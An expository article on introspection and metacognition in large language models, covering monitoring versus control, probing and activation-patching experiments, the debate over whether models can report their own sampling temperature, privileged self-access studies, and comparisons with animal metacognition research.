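# Introspection and metacognition in AI systems: having access to internal states and using it to control reasoning

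## Access, monitoring and control: the terms and how they apply to a language model

Metacognition is a system's capacity to keep track of its own thinking and adjust it. A student uses it when they realise they haven't understood a page and read it again. Introspection is the related capacity to find out about one's own mental states from the inside, without having to watch one's own behaviour. Both terms come from the study of people, but since about 2023 a growing number of researchers have applied them to large language models. These models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they write text by predicting it one small piece at a time.

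A model that detects its own mistakes might correct them or warn its user, and a model that could describe its own workings truthfully would be easier to check. But detecting a mistake, reporting it and correcting it are different abilities, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for another. The main open question is whether a model's reports about itself and its control over itself depend on the same internal mechanisms, on separate ones, or on processes that do not represent the model's own states.

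### A slip in the working

An arithmetic slip shows how these abilities can come apart. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 language models grade-school word problems together with the first steps of a solution, and in some of those solutions they changed one equation so that its result was wrong. In one problem Patricia has $60, which is three times as much as Jethro has, and Carmen needs $7 more to have twice as much as Jethro. How much do they have together? Jethro has $20 and twice that is $40, so Carmen has $33 and the total is $113. The doctored working put Carmen's share at 40 − 7 = $89. A model that has to finish this solution can go one of four ways:

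- It can report the slip and fix it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash worked out Carmen's share as $33, added a note that the partial solution contained a typo, and reached $113.
- It can report the slip and carry on. A model might write that $89 looks wrong and then add it in anyway, for a total of $169.
- It can fix the slip without reporting it. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, opened with a general promise to review the working, derived $33 from the problem statement and reached $113. It never mentioned the $89.
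- It can do neither. On a similar problem about buttons, where the doctored working had 42 + 14 = 54, OpenAI's older and smaller GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28.

Each of the three real cases is a single completion, so it shows what a model did once, which may be less than it can do. Mistral Large might well have named the wrong figure if someone had asked. To show that a model can fix a slip without being able to report it, a researcher would have to ask the model about the slip directly and get a wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini does not always pass over errors, either. It solved 98% of the problems when the working was correct and 73% when it contained a slip, so it must have worked around the wrong figure most of the time. The smallest models did far worse, with Google's Gemma 3 4B falling from 95% to 39%.

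An internal state is the pattern of numerical activity inside a model at a given point in its processing, as distinct from the text it reads or writes. Suppose a wrong equation in a solution puts the model into a state that a correct equation would not have produced. The model has access to that state if the state can influence what the model reports or judges about itself. Introspection means forming a correct report or judgement about one's own internal state because of that state, though researchers dispute what more it requires. By this definition, "I was unsure of that step" would be an introspective report if it were true and the uncertainty itself caused the model to say it. "The solution contains a typo" would not be, because it is about the solution rather than the model's state.

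Monitoring is registering or evaluating how one's own processing is going, for example how likely an answer is to be right. Control is changing that processing in response to what monitoring has registered, by stopping, suppressing, redirecting or repeating it. Metacognition is the two together. A correct answer alone doesn't show control, because a model that solves every problem from scratch, whatever working it is given, will arrive at $33 with no monitoring at all. Gemini 3 Flash recomputed Carmen's share even when the working was correct, so the recomputation is poor evidence that the slip changed how it proceeded. Mistral Large did change its procedure. It simply added up the three amounts when the working was correct, but when the working was doctored it said it would review it and went back to the problem statement. Mistral Large therefore gives somewhat better evidence of control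 than Gemini 3 Flash, even though it did not mention the error and Gemini 3 Flash did. One pair of completions is weak evidence either way, since a model's output can vary from run to run.

These terms all name functions, which are things a system does with information. A model could monitor and control its own processing without having any experiences, and no experiment on these functions settles whether it has experiences.

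### The two-level model from psychology

The developmental psychologist John Flavell first defined "metacognition" in 1976 as "one's knowledge concerning one's own cognitive processes or anything related to them". His examples were noticing that A is harder to learn than B, and thinking that one should double-check C before accepting it as fact. The second example includes both a doubt and an action that would address it. Flavell used the idea to explain why children of different ages approach learning tasks differently.

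Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, distinguished monitoring from control. Their model has an object level, which does the memorising or recalling, and a meta level, which contains a model of what the object level is doing. The object level has no model of the meta level. In monitoring, information flows up and updates the meta level's model. In control, information flows down and makes the object level start, continue or stop an action. They compared monitoring and control to the earpiece and mouthpiece of a telephone handset. Speaking into the handset brings back no information, so a system that controls itself also needs a separate channel for monitoring.

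A student learning vocabulary illustrates the loop. She decides how well she needs to know the words, studies one, judges how well she now knows it, and then keeps studying it or moves on. Her judgement can be badly wrong. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, people were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall all of them, and they later recalled only 49%. Perhaps they stopped because they misjudged their learning, but poor motivation would produce the same result, and Nelson and Narens call for more work on its role. They also found that different kinds of judgement about memory (how hard an item will be to learn, how well one has learned it, whether one would know an answer that won't come to mind) correlate only weakly with each other. Monitoring in people is probably several abilities, so we should be cautious about generalizing from a language model's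 success on one test of it.

Nelson and Narens also describe incomplete versions of the model. A "spylike" mechanism has information about a system but no control over it. A language model that writes that $89 looks wrong and then adds it to the total anyway would fit this description. The opposite mechanism issues commands without any feedback. A language model that reworks every problem, regardless of what it was given, comes close to that.

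Their assumption that the meta level holds a model of the object level is a strong one, because it requires a second-order representation, which is about another of the system's own states. A first-order representation is about the task or the world. For example, "Carmen has $33" is first-order, and "my figure for Carmen is shaky" is second-order. Whether a system needs second-order representations to correct itself is an open question.

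Verbal report is distinct from both monitoring and control. Nelson and Narens used people's reports as their main tool for measuring monitoring, but they treated the reports as data to be explained, and wanted to learn what introspection shows correctly and what it distorts. They also pointed out that distorted introspection can still steer behaviour, since a system may act on whatever information it has about itself. Report and monitoring may differ much more in language models than in people. These models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including a great deal about doubt, confusion and second thoughts, so they can write fluently about such states whether or not anything inside them corresponds.

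AI researchers have adopted the terms monitoring and control, but use them somewhat less precisely. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, count judgements of uncertainty or progress as monitoring, and planning, choosing a strategy and redistributing effort as control. They report that the field has no agreed definition of metacognition. Many papers use the word for any procedure in which a model reflects on its output and revises it, which Liu and colleagues consider only loosely connected to the psychological concept. One stricter definition in their survey requires a model to evaluate its competence from its internal representations, and another requires it to change strategy where failing to do so would hurt its performance. Mistral Large's review counts as metacognition in the loose sense, but we would need to know what happened inside the model to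 tell whether it meets the stricter definitions.

### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has 26 layers.

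Layers pass information to one another through the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result, so the vector leaving the last layer is the sum of everything the components contributed. Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At the word "she", for instance, a head might fetch information from the position of a name several words back. A head can draw only on its own position and earlier ones. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are small networks, process each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. The software adds that token to the end of the text and runs the model again on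 the longer text, so each token the model produces becomes part of its input.

Earlier processing can affect later processing by two routes. The text re-enters the model at the first layer, and attention heads can directly read the internal activity at earlier positions, including activity that was never expressed in words. But a head can read only what those positions held when they reached its own layer, so a head in layer 12 can't read a result that first formed in layer 20. That result can get back to the lower layers only if the model writes it out as text.

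The restriction seems to matter for catching errors. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied four small models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Each model read a short solution containing a sum such as 5 + 8 = 16 and had to complete a statement on whether the solution was valid. The models relied heavily on "consistency heads", attention heads in the lower and middle layers that check whether numbers in the text superficially match. The arithmetic took place mostly in higher layers, so the check ran before the correct sum was fully available. When the researchers added activity from the higher layers to the residual stream lower down, the models became much better at detecting errors. Much larger models may be arranged differently, but the result shows that a model can contain an answer that its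 own checking process is unable to use.

### Rereading text and reading internal states

*Fragile Thoughts* inserted the errors into the text, where any reader could find them, so a model that flags the $89 is proofreading. Much the same holds when a model reviews its own written working, because its words come back to it as input just as the user's do. Rereading is useful, and a model can use it to control its reasoning, but it provides little evidence about access to internal states.

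A slip that has not yet reached the page is a different matter. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers and recorded the residual stream at the equals sign, just before the model wrote the first digit of its answer. They then trained probes, small classifiers that sit outside the model and read its activity. In the deeper layers the activity for the ten digits forms a rough circle, a bit like the numbers on a clock face, so one type of probe reads a digit off an angle. It has two learned weight vectors, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and for a residual stream vector *x* it computes

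θ = atan2(*w*₁·*x*, *w*₂·*x*), and digit = 10θ / 2π.

One probe of this type estimated the digit that the model was about to write, and another estimated the correct digit. The combined detector predicted an error when the two estimates differed. On a test set in which half of the model's answers were wrong, most of the error detectors tested were more than 90% accurate in the late layers and close to chance in the early ones.

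Sun and colleagues checked whether the probes had learned to do the addition themselves. They trained probes on layer 5, where each digit of the numbers to be added could already be read with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes that could add should have been able to find the correct result from that layer, but they recovered it only in much deeper layers. The researchers tentatively conclude that the probes pick up partial and noisy information about the right answer that the model has computed but may not fully use.

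A successful probe therefore does not establish access. It shows that an outside instrument can read the information, but not whether anything in Gemma does. Sun and colleagues then built a correction loop in which a probe flagged suspicious steps in longer problems and a program asked the model to redo them. The loop corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps and introduced no errors into the correct ones. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the probe monitored the model and the researchers' program controlled it.

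Suppose that Gemma had written "I will probably get this wrong" before writing any digit, and that the activity the probes were reading had caused it to do so. That would be access, and rereading could not explain it, because there was no wrong digit to reread. But a model could write the same true sentence without access if it had learned from its training text that language models often get sums wrong, and wrote this before every sum regardless of its internal state.

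These explanations are hard to tell apart because, in ordinary use, the same model given the same text produces the same internal activity, aside from small numerical differences. A report that tracks the internal state will therefore track the text as well. One remedy is to give another observer the same text and test whether it can predict the model's states or behaviour as well as the model itself can. Another is to alter the model's activity while leaving the text unchanged. If the report then changes, the text the model was given cannot be the reason. However, an altered state will often change what the model writes, and the model can then reread its odd output and infer that something is wrong, so the report has to come before the alteration affects the text.

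### Changing an internal state on purpose

Three kinds of intervention do most of the work in later experiments.

Steering adds a vector to the model's internal activity to change its behaviour in a chosen way. The researcher replaces the residual stream *x* at some layer with *x* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction of the change and α sets its strength. A common way to obtain *v* is to average the model's activity over texts that involve some concept and subtract the average over texts that do not. When the vector represents a known concept and the aim is to test whether the model detects it, the method is called concept injection. Steering shows what a state can cause, but a large α can produce patterns of activity that never arise in normal use, so odd behaviour may only be a sign of disruption.

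Ablation removes part of a model's computation to see what depends on it. A researcher can set the output of an attention head to zero or to its average value, or can delete a single direction from the residual stream by replacing the activation *x* with *x* − (*x*·*v*)*v*, where *v* is a unit vector in that direction. If a model can still do arithmetic after an ablation but stops reporting its errors, the reports depended on the removed part. An ablation that has no effect is harder to interpret, because other components sometimes compensate for the missing one.

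Activation patching swaps activity between two runs of the same model. Bertolazzi and colleagues describe the procedure, and their error-detection task makes a convenient example:

1. Run the model on a solution that contains an error, which it correctly labels "invalid", and store the activity of the component under study.
2. Run it on the same solution without the error, which it labels "valid".
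3. Run the error-free solution again, but replace that component's activity with the stored activity from the solution with the error.

If the label moves towards "invalid" even though the text now contains no error, the component carries information about the error that the model uses in its verdict. Patching has an advantage over steering because the inserted activity comes from a real run of the model. Patching is slow when there are many components to test, so Bertolazzi and colleagues used a faster approximation to search for the important connections. For each problem template, 100 to 900 connections (less than 0.1% of the total) were enough to reproduce the models' error detection almost completely. Patching a small subset of the consistency heads was enough to control the verdict.

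The same tools can test whether report and control share a mechanism. Suppose a model both reports slips and fixes them. If ablating one part of the model stops it from reporting slips but not from fixing them, and ablating another part has the reverse effect, the two abilities are at least partly separate. An ablation that abolishes both is less decisive, because it may have disrupted a mechanism they share or merely damaged a basic ability that both need, such as reading the numbers.

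## What a model's self-report must satisfy to count as introspection

Defining introspection as a correct report about an internal state, caused by that state, leaves open how the state must cause the report. A model might read the state directly, or it might infer the state from its own output. Researchers disagree about whether such inference counts as introspection, and some think even a direct reading would not be enough. Much of the argument has been about one test case, in which a model estimates its own sampling temperature.

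### Guessing the temperature

The probabilities from which the software picks each token start out as scores. The temperature, a number that the user can set, controls how strongly the software favours the high scores. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, the probability of that token is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the sampling software picks the higher-scoring one 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5 and 73% at 2. Raising the temperature therefore makes the text less predictable and sometimes incoherent. The software applies the temperature after the model's last layer, so the model has no direct access to it. Temperature is a setting of the software, not a pattern of activity inside the model, but the researchers who debate this case treat it as an internal state.

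In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 about its sampling temperature. When asked directly, the model usually denied having one, and sometimes it interpreted the question as being about body heat. It did better when they asked it to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5 it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5 it wrote of "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "HIGH". Comșa and Shanahan selected these examples and say that the model's judgement was not always accurate. They wanted to clarify a concept rather than measure the ability.

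Comșa and Shanahan count the model's correct answers about its temperature as introspection. On their "lightweight" definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism through a causal process that links the state to the report. Here the temperature shaped the sentence, the model reasoned about the sentence, and the reasoning led to the answer. The definition excludes some other self-reports. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.5 for a poem about elephants and an account of its creative process, it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. It cannot read aloud, and it was most likely imitating how human writers talk about their work.

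Comșa and Shanahan's best reason for setting such a weak requirement comes from theories about people. Many philosophers and psychologists doubt that we observe our own minds directly. They think we work out our own mental states much as we work out other people's, by applying a rough theory of minds to what we have just done or expect to do. If human introspection works that way, it would be odd not to call it introspection when a model does the same. Comșa and Shanahan add that a model could do this reasoning in a hidden monologue before it answers, which would look much like the inner speech that people describe.

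### Inferences that anyone could make

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply with a counterexample in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the reading when he wakes up. He correctly says that he has a fever. His internal state caused the reading and the reading caused his report, so he satisfies the lightweight definition. But few people would say that he had introspected, since anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer.

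Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access. They define introspection as a process that yields information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. The process may make mistakes, as long as a third party using the same amount of computation would make more. Their main reason is that people want introspective models because such models could tell us things we would otherwise need external tools to find out, and a model that only rereads its own output can't do that. Gemini's guess about its temperature fails this standard, since a third party could prompt the model, read the sentence about elephants and make the same guess.

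The definition makes introspection depend partly on what observers can do. A model that could report its coming arithmetic errors might count as introspective while outsiders needed a compute-intensive probe to predict them. If someone then trained an accurate probe that used little compute, the model would no longer count as introspective, although nothing in it had changed. That seems wrong if introspection is a kind of mechanism, but reasonable if the aim is to know when a model's self-reports are worth using.

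Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, looks at the route from the state to the report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria, and three of them concern this route:

- **Accuracy:** the description has to be true.
- **Grounding:** the description has to depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because its developers trained it to is accurate without being grounded.
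- **Internality:** the causal path has to stay inside the model. If the model could have inferred the description from its earlier output, the report does not demonstrate introspective awareness.

The temperature guess is sometimes accurate and may be grounded, but it fails on internality because the temperature affects the answer only through the sentence about elephants. The same goes for a steered model that recognises its obsession with a concept only after writing a few sentences. Lindsey considers this useful, but it lacks the private quality people usually associate with introspection.

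Internality and privileged access often lead to the same verdict, but not always. Suppose a model reads an angry letter and reports, before writing anything else, that it is representing anger. If its internal representation caused the report, the report meets the internality criterion. But it is no evidence of privileged access, because an outsider can use the model's input as well as its output, and anyone who read the letter could have guessed the same thing.

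### Having a state and representing it

Lindsey's fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, requires a model to represent a fact about itself before or while reporting it. Suppose someone asks a model what it is thinking about while a researcher stimulates the part of its activity that makes it say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", as most answers to that question would, and the stimulation then produces "love". The report is accurate, grounded and internal, yet the model may not have represented its own state (as something like "a thought about love") before the word appeared. Lindsey says he has not shown such representations directly, and his concept-injection experiments offer only indirect evidence for them.

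Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, require both privileged access and second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from a second-order representation, one that is about another internal state. They argue that requiring access alone is too weak, because everything a language model does is a computation over its internal activity. A model that labels a film review as negative reads the label off that activity, but nobody thinks it has introspected on its representation of the review, since the label can vary with that representation without being about it.

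Singh and colleagues use computer programs to illustrate the difference between using an internal state and representing it. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, whereas a "reflective" one can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. Transformers use their internal states, and Singh and colleagues want to know whether they also represent them as a reflective program does. They don't think we could find out from the accuracy of a model's reports. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activity passed a threshold. The message would often be right, and the alteration would cause it, but the rule would not be monitoring the state as such. To tell such a rule from real self-monitoring, researchers would need experiments in which the two would produce different reports, and eventually evidence about how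 the model is organised inside.

This standard is demanding, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they are testing a strong notion of introspection. They accept that some philosophers think self-knowledge is ordinary inference, and that models could meet that notion more easily. The temperature guess falls short of the strong notion because it involves no privileged access. Although the model's written reasoning mentions its own temperature, that reasoning relies on the style of a sentence and could apply equally well to a sentence someone else wrote.

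### Thermostats and misidentified selves

In *Missing the Subject*, the philosopher Daria Zakharova thinks that lightweight definitions go wrong in a more basic way. She groups Comșa and Shanahan with the philosophers Kammerer and Frankish, who proposed in 2023 that a system introspects when it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. She objects that monitoring oneself and adjusting one's behaviour are far too common to pick out introspection. In her example, a smart heating system has thermostats in every room that exchange readings, adjust the temperature and send updates to the owner's phone. The system monitors, controls and reports on itself, but it doesn't introspect. The human immune system also regulates itself without introspection.

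Kammerer and Frankish could answer that the states of a heating system are not mental states. Zakharova replies that, on their view, a system need not represent its states *as* mental, so the mechanism could be the same for mental and non-mental states. This is a fair point about mechanisms, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a model's reports are reliable, since the heating system's updates are good reports about temperature.

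Zakharova also makes two positive demands. The first is that the states belong to a persistent subject, and she thinks that feeding a chat history back into a model at every turn creates too weak a connection to provide one. The second is what philosophers call immunity to error through misidentification. If I feel hungry, I may be wrong about the feeling, but I can't sensibly wonder whether the hungry person is me or somebody else. A model that infers a high temperature from a wild sentence about elephants lacks this immunity, because the inference would be just as good if another model had written the sentence. Zakharova therefore thinks the case doesn't count as introspection even on the lightweight account, since Kammerer and Frankish themselves exclude a scientist who learns about his own mind by applying a theory to data about his behaviour.

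Philosophers still dispute whether human introspection always has this immunity. Requiring a persistent subject would rule out current models whatever researchers found inside them, and it is hard to see what experiment would show that a model had met the requirement. The question about misidentification, however, leads to a test. If a model's judgement about itself rests on public information, another model with the same information should do equally well.

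### The outside observer

Psychologists developed this kind of test on people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct introspective access to their higher mental processes. In one of their studies, shoppers judged articles of clothing in a row and chose the rightmost four times as often as the leftmost. The shoppers said they had chosen based on the quality of the fabric, and denied that position had mattered when the researchers asked.

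A mistaken explanation doesn't show how the person arrived at it. To investigate that, Nisbett and Wilson used outside observers in another study. Subjects learned lists of words, some of which made them more likely to give particular answers to later questions, and then guessed which words had influenced them. The observers guessed which words would have an influence. Their guesses were unrelated to the words' real effects but agreed closely with the subjects' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on the same shared ideas about what plausibly causes what, and that the subjects had no advantage in explaining their own answers.

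A test of privileged access needs the true cause, the subject's report about it, and a report from someone who has only public information. Without the outsider's report, a model that is right about itself 70% of the time might seem to have privileged access, even if an outsider could do just as well.

The comparison between subjects and observers has weaknesses too. In the word study both groups did badly, which is a different finding from both doing well. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) also criticised the use of agreement between the two as evidence that subjects lack access. A subject who knew the real cause would agree with an observer who guessed it, so a safer test is whether the subject is more accurate than the observer.

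Song and colleagues examined that question in their temperature experiment, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as available in June 2025. Each model wrote a factual, a "crazy" or an unspecified sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*), and then judged whether its own temperature was high or low. The researchers ran each of the nine prompts three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, for a total of 567 responses per model.

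The wording of the request affected the answers much more than the temperature did. Every model nearly always answered "HIGH" when asked for a crazy sentence and "LOW" when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. Three of the four also answered "HIGH" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. A user can reverse the answer by adding one adjective to the prompt, so even the claim that these reports are grounded looks doubtful.

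To compare models' judgements of themselves with those of outsiders, Song and colleagues took the sentences that the models had written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. They showed each sentence, with a description of the request behind it, to all four models and asked whether the writer's temperature had been high or low. They then compared three kinds of judgement: a model's reflection on a sentence within the response that contained it, a judgement by the same model in a fresh context, and a judgement by a different model. None was better than chance, and models judged their own temperature no better than another model's.

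The comparison between reflecting and judging afresh is not entirely fair. The judges ran at a temperature of 0, while a model reflecting on its own wild sentence ran at 1.5 or more, which could have scrambled its answer. But this difference does not affect the finding that a model judging its own sentence afresh, at a temperature of 0, did no better than a different model judging the same sentence.

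The result could have been positive, even though the model can't read the temperature setting. As a model writes, its activity at each position reflects the probability it assigns to each possible next token. A run of tokens that it had considered unlikely would suggest a high temperature, and another model would have only its own, different probabilities to go on. The models in the experiment evidently made no good use of this information. We can learn little from a null result on such an obscure quantity about states that a model uses all the time. But the experiment does show that a correct answer about temperature, like the one Gemini gave to Comșa and Shanahan, is not good evidence of anything beyond reading the text.

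*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a later paper by other researchers, adapts the standard into a strict test of privileged access to a different kind of internal quantity.

### Whether models predict themselves best

An earlier study, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), gave a more encouraging answer. It tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on examples of that behaviour could. The questions were hypothetical. For example, a model might be asked what the second character of its output would be if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without first working through the problem in writing.

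Models could not predict their own behaviour well without training, so Binder and colleagues trained them on about 30,000 examples and tested them on held-out kinds of task. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained other models to predict the first model's behaviour, using the same number and mix of examples. The table shows how often each of two models correctly predicted its own behaviour and the other's.

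| Behaviour to predict | Llama 3.1 70B as predictor | GPT-4o as predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, so lack of ability is unlikely to explain why it predicted the behaviour of Llama (a model from Meta) poorly. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, and more training examples did not close the gap. In a further experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it about the change. On questions where its behaviour had shifted, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

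The ability was narrow. Models failed to beat simple guessing when the behaviour was a longer piece of text, such as a film review. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a user's hint or challenge would sway them. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5%.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may simulate themselves by working out internally what they would say and then identifying the second character of that answer. This would explain why the models succeeded with short answers but not long ones. It would also make the result less like introspection in the stronger senses. Singh and colleagues accept that such a simulation would give a model privileged access, but point out that it needs no second-order representation, because the model would only run its ordinary processing and take one more step.

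Song and colleagues cite the study as evidence of privileged self-access, but whether it meets their own standard is less clear than they suggest. Their definition compares the model with any third party who has the same computing budget, and in the temperature case they allow the third party to prompt the model. A third party who could prompt Llama could give it the sentence about the mountain and look at the second character, with about the same amount of computing and hardly any errors. Binder and colleagues note that one could just run the model. The study shows an advantage over other models, which is a weaker claim than an advantage over every third party with the same computing budget.

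Llama and GPT-4o also differ in their training data and in much else, so each might predict itself better without introspecting, simply because it resembles itself more than it resembles the other. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, without training them further. To control for resemblance, the study included near twins that differed only in the random seed used to start their training. These twins behave very much alike, but a model that consults its own states should still predict itself better than it predicts its twin.

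The study compared two measures of what a model "thinks" about language. The direct measure takes two sentences that differ slightly, one grammatical and one not (for instance "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks"), and compares the probabilities that the model gives them:

Δ_direct = log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂).

The other measure is how strongly the model prefers one answer when asked a question in words, such as which of the two sentences is better English. If a model can consult its own knowledge of language, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match those of a very similar model.

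After the researchers controlled for similarity between models, a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted another model's. Similar models did predict one another better than dissimilar ones, but the correlation between a model's answers and any model's probabilities, including its own, never exceeded 0.25. The analysis used 294 sentence pairs on which the models and methods disagreed to some degree, because pairs that every model gets right can't show whether a model has special knowledge of itself. A second experiment asked which of two words better continued a text and found the same pattern. Some of its texts were random strings of words, which have no correct continuation for the models to agree on, so self-knowledge should have been easier to detect.

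The models did well on grammar by both measures, so they didn't fail simply because they misunderstood the questions. They apparently use partly different knowledge of grammar when they answer questions about it than when they write. This is strong evidence against privileged access to these particular probabilities in these models. It doesn't conflict outright with the 2024 result, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and asked about different behaviour. Training might create an ability that models otherwise lack, or the earlier advantage might shrink if the rival predictor were nearly identical to the model it was predicting, but we can't tell which from either study.

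The question also remains open for newer models. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (October 2026) describes privileged access in language models as debated and says that its own results don't settle whether models have it before special training. It proposes testing this by training a different model to predict the original model's responses, much as Binder and colleagues did.

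### Correcting oneself without a report

All of this concerns what a model reports, but a system might use information about itself without reporting it. For example, a hypothetical version of the small model Gemma 2 2B could detect that it is about to write a wrong digit, using the kind of internal activity that Sun and colleagues' probes could read. It could then redo the sum and write the right digit without ever mentioning this, even when asked.

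Comșa and Shanahan define introspection only for self-reports, so the imagined Gemma does not qualify by their wording. They draw on a definition by Kammerer and Frankish that requires no report, only that the system represent its current states in a way that can guide its behaviour. Gemma would qualify under that definition if the activity that triggers the correction counts as such a representation. Zakharova treats the two definitions as one account, but they differ on whether a system that controls itself without reporting its states can introspect. She would deny that Gemma introspects either way, since a model that monitors and corrects itself has done no more than the heating system.

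Lindsey wrote his criteria for descriptions, but he adds that introspection can exist without descriptions. People who can neither speak nor write presumably still introspect, and some animals may too. His criteria could be adapted by replacing the description with the correction, which would have to depend on the internal state and begin before the wrong digit appeared in the text. The imagined Gemma's correction meets both conditions, but we could find out whether Gemma also represents its own state only by examining its internals.

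The definition by Song and colleagues mentions information, not reports, so a model could meet it without reporting anything. An outsider can easily add two numbers, but doesn't know which digit Gemma is about to write before it has written anything. If Gemma's internal check predicted its mistakes better than an outsider could with the same amount of computation, Gemma would meet the definition even if it couldn't answer any questions about itself.

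Whether the model meets Singh and colleagues' standard depends on what triggers the correction. The trigger might be a representation that the current answer is unreliable, or it might be a threshold, with the model recomputing whenever some quantity in its activity gets too large. In the second case, nothing in the model would represent its own states, so it would fail the standard however many errors it fixed.

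## Whether controlling one's thinking requires knowing about it

Philosophers and psychologists have argued for more than twenty years about whether animals can, like the imagined Gemma, control what they do without representing their own states. Macaques avoid questions they would probably get wrong, and the dispute is over whether this requires them to know, in any sense, that they are unsure.

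### Monkeys that decline to answer

In a typical experiment, a monkey looks at a pattern of pixels and classifies it as sparse or dense. A correct answer earns a reward, and a wrong one delays the next trial. The monkey can also choose a symbol that skips straight to the next trial. Most macaques skip more often as the patterns get harder, and many researchers concluded from this that the animals are aware of their own uncertainty.

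Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, think this conclusion was premature. They use the definition from human psychology, in which metacognition is cognition about cognition and so requires second-order representations, such as "I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer". One process can control another without representing it, as attention controls perception. Monitoring doesn't require second-order representations either. The brain constantly checks unattended sights and sounds for anything relevant, but it does this by evaluating what is seen and heard, without representing the seeing or hearing itself.

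Carruthers and Williams allow that a monkey might represent its own uncertainty without having a concept of uncertainty, just as someone can think "that might be dangerous" about a dark shape in the forest without recognising it as a bear. But the monkey would have to represent its uncertainty somehow, and they think it can skip the hard trials without doing so. On their account, the monkey imagines choosing "dense", expects that this will probably end in a wait, and feels bad about that option, so skipping feels better by comparison.

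A simple formula shows how little this requires. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right, *R* the value of the reward and *C* the cost of the wait, and suppose that skipping is worth nothing either way. The monkey should answer if

*pR* − (1 − *p*)*C* > 0.

Every term describes the outcome of an action. With invented values of *R* = 1 and *C* = 1.5, a monkey that can only guess between two answers expects 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 from guessing, so it skips. A monkey that minds the wait less, with *C* = 0.5, expects 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so it guesses.

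Real monkeys differ in a similar way. Capuchins at first made no adaptive use of the skip option, and some researchers took this as the boundary between primates with and without metacognition. Carruthers and a colleague suggested in 2012 that capuchins might just be less sensitive to risk. When other researchers later gave capuchins six options, so that a guess would succeed less than 20% of the time, the capuchins began to skip the hard trials. The formula gives the same result, because with a one-in-six chance of success, a guess has an expected value of 0.17 − 0.42 = −0.25 even for the monkey that minds the wait less. The capuchins' change in behavior supports the risk account but doesn't rule out the rival one, because an animal aware of its uncertainty would also have little reason to skip when guesses often succeeded.

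The formula also doesn't specify where *p* comes from. If the monkey estimates *p* from how well it is perceiving the pattern, the estimate might be about the pattern or about its own perception, and we can't tell which from its skipping alone.

People who do these tasks skip much the same trials as macaques, and they explain that they felt uncertain. Carruthers (2004), in *Monitoring without metacognition*, treats such reports as people's interpretations of their own behaviour, and denies that the states they describe cause it. In a memory task, for example, a person might explain, "If I could recall what was on the screen, I took the test." But Carruthers, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, points out that she could have followed the simpler rule "take the test only if X was on the screen", with a memory image supplying the X. That rule doesn't mention her memory. She may well have been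 uncertain, and even aware of it, without that awareness affecting her choice.

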